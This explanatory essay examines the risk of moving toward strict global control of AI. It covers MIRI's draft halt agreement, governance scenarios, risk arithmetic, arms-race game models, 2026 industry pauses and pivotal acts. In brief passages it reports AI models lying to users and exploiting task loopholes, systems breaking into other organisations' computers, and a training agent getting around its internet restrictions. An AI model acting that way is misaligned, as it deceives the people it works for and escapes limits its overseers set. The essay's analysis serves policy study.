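# Transition risk in AI governance: can the world reach strict global control of AI without a catastrophe on the way?

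## The transition to global control and how its risk adds up

Transition risk in AI governance is the total chance of catastrophe on the way from today's weak rules to strict global control. Strict global control means a worldwide, verified and enforced regime that can stop anyone from building AI above an agreed level of danger. Rival governments that distrust each other would have to build it, probably in a hurry, and the attempt could set off a race, an attack on another country's data centres or a seizure of power by whoever runs the regime. A regime that would be safe once in place may still be a poor choice if a catastrophe on the way to it is too likely.

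Most of the debate concerns two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at nearly all of it. AGI could lead quickly to ASI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI able to do AI research could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. The paper was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

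Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or humanity intend. This is difficult because developers train these systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training is an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can yet set a model's goal by editing its weights directly.

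A leading AI model is trained on thousands of specialised chips, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 (four trillion trillion) FLOP. More operations generally make a model more capable, but so do better algorithms, which makes it harder to hold AI below a given level of danger by counting operations.

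### Why some authors want control everywhere

Scher and colleagues start from the claim that AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds ASI. As evidence, they point to easier problems that companies had not solved by 2025: users could still talk leading models into outputs the developers had tried to prevent, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to their users. They acknowledge that they do not defend the claim in full, though their case for a halt depends heavily on it. In *The Problem*, MIRI calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development. Opinion in the field is more divided. A 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite asked respondents from the top AI conferences how likely an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, would be if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. 38% of them put the chance at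 10% or more, and the majority put it lower.

If the claim about alignment is right, a misaligned ASI threatens everyone wherever it is, so a halt (an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI) works only if nobody can opt out. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Bostrom's vulnerable world argument applies the same reasoning beyond AI, to inventions that might let almost anyone wreck civilisation unless policing is nearly total.

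The demand for strictness comes mostly from the pace of algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a training run at a fixed limit would produce a model that takes about eighty times as much computing to train today. Single discoveries can move faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven by itself. A limit on chips alone would therefore become less effective over time, until ordinary consumer computers could produce dangerous models and inspectors had nothing useful left to inspect. This is the reason for the most controversial part of the proposal, a ban on some research. On this view, governments also cannot wait for a clear sign of danger, because nobody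 can reliably predict at what point in training a dangerous ability will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, someone has to police its use as well.

Scher and colleagues are more confident in dismissing some less drastic plans than others. One plan is to build defences instead of imposing a halt. They reply that attack may take fewer resources than defence in some fields, most likely biological weapons, and that even where defence eventually wins, there will be a dangerous period first. Another plan is to have early AGI solve alignment for us. They reply that such systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy, but they allow that the plan might work in the hands of people far more cautious than today's developers. They also accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but object that it might not be enough. Others who share the worry want a delay with an end date.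 According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes holding off superintelligence until 2040 because it believes people can slow its arrival but cannot prevent it.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is a detailed proposal for strict global control. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later, and would attract or pressure nearly every other country into joining the agreement. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than many near-frontier models of 2025 had used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would track new ones through the supply chain. Any cluster larger than the equivalent of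 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that advances general AI or undermines inspection. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the skills to do such research. People could keep using existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars could keep improving. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the offending project. The restrictions would stay until, for example, alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed on methods that work for ASI, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues saw no political will for the full agreement in 2025, so they propose building up to it in stages.

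They believed the scheme would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it then. They did not promise that it would be sufficient in later years, because chips spread, states may build secret facilities, and new methods may need less computing power.

### Four directions the world might take

A few months before the draft agreement, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI, only one of which is the halt. In Light-Touch, private companies go on developing AI with little government interference, roughly as in May 2025. In the US National Project, the US government takes charge and races to build ASI first. If the system does what its makers intend, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others, and could shut down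 every rival project. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep each other's AI below some level of danger by threatening to sabotage any project that goes further, an idea close to what its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In Off Switch and Halt, which Barnett and Scher favour, countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI and later use them together.

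One scenario can lead to another. Barnett and Scher doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will not leave AI to company boards once it matters to their militaries. One natural next stage is a national project. Either scenario can turn into Threat of Sabotage if rivals become alarmed. Threat of Sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can reliably interfere in time. Arranging that much visibility might take enough cooperation to gradually turn the scenario into an off switch. A successful national project would also end in a form of strict global control, with one country in charge. The world could therefore reach strict global control by more than one route, and the routes could fail in very different ways.

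Barnett and Scher rated each scenario for four dangers: loss of control to AI, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and lock-in, meaning a political order that nobody may be able to undo.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
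| Light-Touch | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| Threat of Sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |

These ratings are judgements, and they follow mainly from how Barnett and Scher describe each scenario. Someone who thought alignment easier would rate the national project more favourably in the first column. The low rating for war in the top row follows almost directly from the assumption that the powers have already decided to cooperate. It doesn't cover how they came to cooperate or what they did to each other beforehand. Barnett and Scher's tree of the paths between scenarios also assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at each step. It therefore omits the failures, including those on the branches that lead to a halt, which make up the transition risk.

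### State risk and step risk

Adding up those failures requires the distinction between state risk and step risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took up in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020). State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given situation. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid strike. Without any means of deflection, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it can happen. Step risk comes once, from a particular change, however long the situations before and after it last. Some writers, including Ord, use "transition risk" for step risk alone, but here it means all the risk along the way, including whatever accumulates during the transition.

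The distinction affects how fast to act. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about the book, described state risks as the ones to deal with as fast as possible and step risks as the ones to handle with care. The EA Forum entry makes a weaker claim about step risks. It says they create no presumption for hurrying or for waiting, and that the choice depends entirely on whether the step gets safer with time.

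*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the idea to ASI itself, treated as a pure step. Risk jumps when someone builds the first ASI and then stops rising, since either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned ASI exists that can remove the remaining dangers. Delay gives alignment researchers more time but leaves the world exposed to other risks for longer. The paper roughly estimates that an ASI built in 2022 would have had perhaps a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment work might reduce that chance by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for other risks are far lower, at about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks together and about 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war. A year's delay would then cut the risk from AI by one percentage point and add 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk. Even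 if the reduction in AI risk were a hundred times smaller, delay would still lower the total risk on these figures. The paper's best argument for haste is that an aligned ASI might help the world through other dangerous steps, above all new biological technology, and counting these shifts the balance.

Bostrom also judged the dangers of remaining in the world before ASI to be low relative to those of the step to ASI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We see no sign of other civilisations in the sky, so some stage between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be very hard to pass. A runaway ASI is a poor candidate for that stage, because it would presumably spread and be visible. If the hard stage is still ahead of us, it more likely comes before ASI. One participant answered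 that the known risks, even added together, do not look nearly deadly enough, which suggests the hard stage is behind us. The argument is too speculative to yield a number, but it is relevant to any plan for a long halt, because a world that halts AI stays in the period before ASI that worried Amodei.

The move to strict global control carries both one-time and ongoing risks. Some dangers come once, such as the first use of force against a country that refuses to stop. Others last throughout the transition, which takes years. The world may be in more danger during those years than it was before, because each government is unsure whether the others will sign and is tempted to advance its AI as far as it can before inspections begin.

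### Adding up the danger

Let λ be the yearly danger without control. If it stays constant, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is

e^(−λT)

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of surviving many successive short periods. At a yearly risk of 2%, the chance of survival is 82% after ten years and 50% after about 35.

With control, the calculation has more parts. The transition lasts d years, with a yearly danger ν. The one-off steps within it go wrong with a combined probability p. Afterwards the world lives under control with a yearly danger μ, which covers cheating, abuse of the controllers' power and whatever dangers have nothing to do with AI. For any period T longer than the transition, the chance of getting through is

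e^(−νd) × (1 − p) × e^(−μ(T − d))

The following numbers are invented to show how the risk adds up, and are not estimates. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is now 2% a year (λ). The transition takes three years (d), during which racing and sabotage raise the risk to 5% a year (ν), and its one-off steps add a further 5% (p). Under control, the risk is 0.5% a year (μ).

| Years from the start | Chance of getting through without control | Chance with control |
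|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 82% |
| 10 | 82% | 79% |
| 12.4 | 78% | 78% |
| 30 | 55% | 71% |
| 50 | 37% | 65% |

For more than a decade the world that tries for control is worse off than the world that does not. It breaks even after about 12.4 years. Setting the two formulas equal gives the general rule:

T = [(ν − μ)d − ln(1 − p)] / (λ − μ)

If the transition were instant, with only the 5% step, the wait to break even would fall to 3.4 years. Without the step but with the three slow years, it would be 9 years. On these numbers, most of the added risk comes from the time spent in transition, and each extra year of transition delays the break-even by three years. A ten-year transition would not break even for about 33 years.

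The denominator matters as much, because control helps only by lowering the yearly danger from λ to μ. If the reduction is small, break-even takes a long time, such as 31 years when 1.5% a year remains under control. If μ equals or exceeds λ, control never breaks even, which could happen if λ is small. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% for the whole century, already allowing for serious efforts to prevent it. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.1% a year, and a regime that left 0.5% a year would be worse than no regime.

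But hardly anyone who fears ASI thinks the danger is spread evenly over time. If it comes all at once, when someone builds ASI, the risk without global control is the chance q that this goes wrong, however many years one counts. On the invented numbers, the chance of getting through the transition is e^(−0.15) × 0.95, or about 82%, so the risk to compare with q is an 18% chance of catastrophe from the transition alone.

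An 18% transition risk is too high if the danger from ASI is 10%. Scher and colleagues are right that no industry would be allowed to run a 10% risk of killing everyone, but governments could still do worse by running an 18% risk to escape it. If the danger from ASI is 30%, the same transition may be worth attempting, since an 82% chance of getting through is better than 70%, though a continuing risk of half a percent a year would erase that advantage about 31 years after the transition ends. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous the transition is and disagree about whether to attempt it. Someone who accepts MIRI's view that extinction is the default outcome could accept a much riskier transition than this one. Someone who holds Ord's 10% estimate should reject it unless its risk could be cut to less than about half.

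The transition also has to finish before ASI arrives. Suppose ASI is only two years off and the three-year effort fails to prevent it. The world has then run a 5% annual risk for two years and still faces the 30% danger, which leaves a 63% chance of getting through, against 70% for a world that never tried. On these numbers, a failed attempt is worse than none, and the effort is worth making only if it has better than about a 36% chance of finishing first. That threshold is sensitive to small changes in ν, so the exact figure is unreliable.

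Which version of the sum to use depends on how AI would bring about a catastrophe, which is still disputed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of one decisive event, such as an overt takeover by uncontrollable superintelligence, with an accumulative one in which many smaller disruptions wear down economic and political structures until they cross some threshold. A single q fits the decisive picture, while the accumulative one is closer to a yearly danger that rises over time, since each disruption would leave the world weaker for the next.

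### What the sum leaves out

The formulas multiply the chances of getting through each part, which assumes that the parts are independent. They probably share causes. If the great powers are on bad terms, the negotiations, the first inspections and the years under control will all be more dangerous. This kind of correlation slightly raises the chance of getting through every part, because failures tend to occur in the same scenarios. Suppose relations are equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two stages has a 90% chance of going well if they are good and a 70% chance if they are bad. The chance of passing both stages is 65%, while multiplying the average chances gives 64%.

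Damage that carries over from one stage to the next is more serious. Ord told Fitch that great-power war raises other risks, and guessed that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. A clash in the second year of a transition might kill relatively few people but still ruin the trust that inspections depend on, leaving the world with a control regime under which the risk is 1.5% a year instead of the 0.5% planners had counted on. A formula with fixed values for ν, p and μ omits such a clash entirely.

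The sum also leaves out losses short of extinction. It counts a world only as having come through or not, so the result depends heavily on which outcomes count as coming through. Ord counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose its future without dying out. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive wars, terrorism and economic upheaval caused by AI, but could not recover from a misaligned ASI. If so, an 18% chance of a terrible war can't be compared directly with a 10% chance of extinction, and the bad bargain above might be defensible. Other omissions count against control. The draft agreement would forgo useful AI abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and people who might have lived longer with the help of advanced AI would die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026) gives these deaths great weight in *Optimal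 Timing for Superintelligence*.

The last omission is the risk of ending control. Most advocates of a halt want it to give way eventually to carefully built ASI, and lifting it carries its own risk. In the example where building ASI now carries a 30% risk, a world that lifted control straight after the transition would have faced less total risk only if the risk from ASI had by then fallen below about 14%. After ten years under control, with a 0.5% risk each year, it would have to be below 10%.

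## Racing before an agreement is reached

Racing is a major reason to expect more danger while governments are still building strict global control. Until an agreement binds everyone, a government or company can gain by getting ahead, and one way to do that is to spend less time on safety. A government that expects a ban may also hurry to finish whatever the ban will forbid.

### How competition wears down safety

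*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes the first of these problems with a small mathematical model that later papers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

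A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Cutting safety can improve a score by at most 1, so it rarely changes the winner when μ is large but nearly always does when μ is close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

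Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against that, it now runs an extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety, and a greater role for skill raises it. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, neither team has any reason to cut corners. A cut of one percentage point would gain half a point and cost half a point, so the risk of disaster is zero.

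If each team knows its own capability, a weak team knows that it can win only if its rival is weak too, and that taking precautions could make it lose. In the same example, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1 accepts a 50% chance of disaster if it wins. The average risk across the likely winners is 33%.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety depends only on its capability lead, Δ, and the level of enmity, e. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its safety to more than Δ below the leader's. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is worth nothing to the second team, so it will make that cut as long as it has any safety left to give up. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to Δ (in general, to Δ/e). At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 therefore means a 90% chance of disaster, and the average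 risk over all possible leads is 42%.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the other patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, full information can be safer than private information, where each team knows only its own capability. Under private information, extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a larger group is less likely to have a weak winner.

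The result about information creates a problem for anyone negotiating strict global control. Governments need to know what their rivals have before they can agree on limits, but if the talks then fail, they go back to racing with a better idea of how close the race is. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because it makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Their model is also limited here because it assumes that no team can decide not to build AI, and that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to risk coming second. People who think nobody yet knows how to align an ASI would reject the second assumption.

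### When pausing serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) models two states, a front-runner and a laggard, that compete for ASI and can each race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no risk of causing a catastrophe. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose ASI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

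When two equally capable states have W = 1 and the uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI is low (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), each has a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. If its rival pauses, a state's expected payoff is therefore 0.5 from pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing. Pausing is then better if C exceeds about 1.6, meaning that, compared with losing, a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the rival races, pausing is better only if C exceeds about 8.9.

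When C is below the lower threshold of 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and the upper threshold of 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect. Anything that makes victory less valuable or corner-cutting less decisive lowers the thresholds. With W at 0.7, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. With twice as much uncertainty, a state that races while the other pauses wins only 68% of the time, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

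A large lead creates a different problem, because it may make the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. It then prefers to pause, even against a racing rival, once C passes about 1.4. But the laggard will not join a pause until C reaches about 3.6, because racing is its only real hope of winning. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

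The result depends on the assumption that states regard a catastrophe as much worse than defeat. Roussel and colleagues present this as a departure from the earlier model, but that model can express the same preference as low enmity. In both models, the choice depends on the gap between victory and defeat as a share of the gap between victory and catastrophe. This share is e in the earlier model and W/(1 + C) in Roussel and colleagues' model. At W = 1, the two thresholds correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. A moratorium is thus in both states' interest if each considers defeat much less bad than catastrophe. That is plausible, but governments in a rivalry do not always behave as if it were true.

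The pause is also milder than the halt that MIRI proposes, because somebody always builds ASI in this game. Even when both states pause, one of them still wins, safely, and gains the full advantage. A country that is far behind would gain little from such a pause, whereas a real halt would prevent both states from building ASI. The game is therefore more informative about careful development than about stopping for decades. It is also played only once and treats each state as a single actor, which leaves out elections and company lobbying.

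Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But public support for caution is weak evidence of how a government weighs catastrophe against defeat by China, which is what C and W measure.

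The results of other recent game-theory models depend on similar inputs. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research institute RAND, includes states' beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) added risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and found that they could create conditions for cooperation.

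### The case for racing

Many supporters of racing think a rival would never pause. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticizes the case for racing, which it says assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. AGI could also cure diseases and raise incomes, and racing could bring those benefits sooner. Alignment researchers may need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with their research, in which case slowing AI would slow alignment too. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a short lead could quickly become a very long one.

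Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make the world safer. A country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on alignment, then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce and that "there is no pause button". On this view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer that neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does.

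In their reply, *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that a rival would therefore have strong reason to steal the project's results or attack it before it finishes. Keeping spies out would protect the project's lead but make an attack more likely. The first premise also makes losing control more likely, because AI would have to improve extremely fast around the level of ASI to leave every rival behind, and faster improvement leaves less time to develop ways of controlling it. A slower, steady lead might win too, but it would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Even if the project avoided these dangers, it would put enormous power in the hands of the few people who run it.

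This is a strong argument against treating the race as a contest with a safe prize at the end, but a rational state could still enter. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. The United States is about to build ASI and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control, so it builds. To change that decision, an inspection regime would have to lower the United States' estimate of the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%.

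Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by changing the payoffs in stages. Both papers use illustrative numbers for the payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the ranking matters. Still, the numbers can be used to calculate how confident a state would have to be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

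| Version of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| After counting the risks and doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

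Calling the situation a "trust dilemma" therefore does not settle whether a state should race. A state that sees a 30% chance of its rival holding back should race in the third row of the table but not in the fourth. In the 2025 paper, counting the dangers of racing and doubting the prize only removes the advantage of racing alone. The step that matters most is raising the value of holding back together from 3 to 5, which makes restraint attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this increase on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the remaining risks, so someone who thinks cooperation will fail has no reason to accept it.

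Their reasons for lowering the other payoffs depend less on that question. Solving alignment would leave other dangers in place, including misuse, war and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, and many of the remedies are laws and agreements that cannot be hurried. Racing also undermines the technical work that is supposed to make it safe. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

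They also doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate anyone. AI at a hypothetical level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Thieves could copy a leading model, and rivals could sabotage the project training the next one. A rapid feedback loop in AI research might still open a decisive gap, but any government would then find it harder to keep control of the systems that gave it the lead.

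Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, identify three dangers for a country that races: it may be overtaken, it may trigger a war, or it may lose control of the AI even if it wins. They also answer Aschenbrenner's argument about a comfortable lead. His plan requires the United States to reach artificial superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and then to make China accept its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It also requires a US government that would use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration would do so. It talks of global AI dominance, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

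Researchers have not settled what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position, because they think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of development. For example, it could make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military AI.

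It is also unclear whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and think China is not obviously trying to reach ASI first, at least in public. The United States has also been inconsistent, loosening its export controls enough to let some advanced Nvidia chips go to China. None of this rules out a secret programme. But if American leaders race because they wrongly believe that China is racing, they may lead China to start.

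### The rush before a ban

All these models assume that the rules stay the same throughout the race, but negotiations change the rules, and people act before the change. If governments expect a ban on large training runs in two years, those two years become the last chance to carry them out legally. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country could keep using a stronger model that it finished just before the deadline. Inspectors would have to search for chips bought before then, which is a reason to buy early. A government that expects its rivals to cheat also has a reason to start its own hidden project before the inspectors arrive. And if the limits preserve each side's relative position, each side wants to be ahead when they take effect.

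Climate economists call a similar problem the green paradox, a term from Hans-Werner Sinn. Owners of oil and coal who expect stricter climate policy later may extract and sell more now, so a policy meant to cut emissions raises them at first. The evidence that this happens on a large scale is weak. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, studied the American Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 and which took effect in 1995. Coal prices fell between those dates, as the theory predicts, and coal use may have risen a little, but power plants did not burn more of the high-sulphur coal the programme targeted. Market conditions and other regulations seem to have prevented such an increase.

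Nuclear testing is a closer parallel. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests from 31 October. In the seven weeks before that date, the United States carried out 37 nuclear tests and safety experiments in Nevada, and the Soviet Union was also testing heavily. These were rival states that cared more about security than profit, and they had weapons designs ready to test. The moratorium still went ahead and lasted almost three years.

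The comparison with fossil fuels is only partly useful for AI. An oil owner has a fixed stock to sell, whereas an AI developer that wants to hurry needs more chips, power and skilled people, all of which are scarce. An expected ban may also discourage investment, since a data centre that opens shortly before the ban has little time to earn back its cost. That should restrain companies more than governments, which may want the computing power for military reasons even if it loses money. But a few extra months of burning coal do limited harm, while a single rushed training run could produce the system the ban was meant to prevent. Even a small speed-up in anticipation of a ban could therefore be dangerous if developers are already close to building such a system.

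No major AI power has announced a date for such a ban, so we can only guess how much racing an announcement would cause. Negotiators could reduce it by leaving as little time as possible between announcing the limits and enforcing them, or by applying the limits to any model trained after the day talks become public. The second option works only if governments can later establish when a model was trained.

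### Restraint under competition in 2026

In 2026 the leading American developers gave some indication of how restraint works before any agreement exists. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts when everyone knows who is ahead and by how much: the leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows.

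Developers paused some training in the summer, after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

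On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators may catch dangerous systems, but they do not slow anyone down by themselves. Slowing down depends on the other two steps, which require competitors and governments to act, as one would expect in a trust dilemma.

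Others were less receptive. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, although he noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump dismissed the idea of slowing down. The accord he and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is not legally enforceable.

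OpenAI went further later that month, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and much of their use, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. In the same week Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though with restricted access at first.

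These episodes count against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. OpenAI accepted a real loss even though no agreement was in force and rivals were still releasing models. But each pause followed a failure in the company's own systems, and carrying on could have brought lawsuits and lost customers. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. The episodes are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would stop for years because of a danger it had not yet seen, while its competitors continued.

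## Pivotal acts by a single actor

If competitors will not stop voluntarily, one of them might try to stop the rest. A pivotal act is a single action, usually taken with the help of powerful AI, that prevents anyone from later building catastrophic AI. In the usual version, one group builds an AI that is just safe enough to perform one limited task, and uses it to end every other dangerous project. This would avoid the years of bargaining and incomplete inspections that make a negotiated transition risky.

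In terms of the earlier calculation, the group accepts a larger step risk to avoid most of the state risk. The hypothetical three-year transition had an 82% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Over the same three years, an instant pivotal act would do better only if its chance of going wrong were below about 17%. But the group must first build the AI, probably while others race to do the same, and the risk during those years counts too.

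### From decisive advantage to pivotal act

The idea grew out of Bostrom's work on what a large technological lead would allow. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. An actor with a decisive lead in AI could create a singleton by keeping everyone else from catching up. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, but he warned that trying to create one by force against opponents with significant power could be harmful and dangerous.

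Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Even sole possession of a very destructive weapon may not provide one. The book's online reading group debated the example of the American monopoly on atomic bombs under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first years after the war. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

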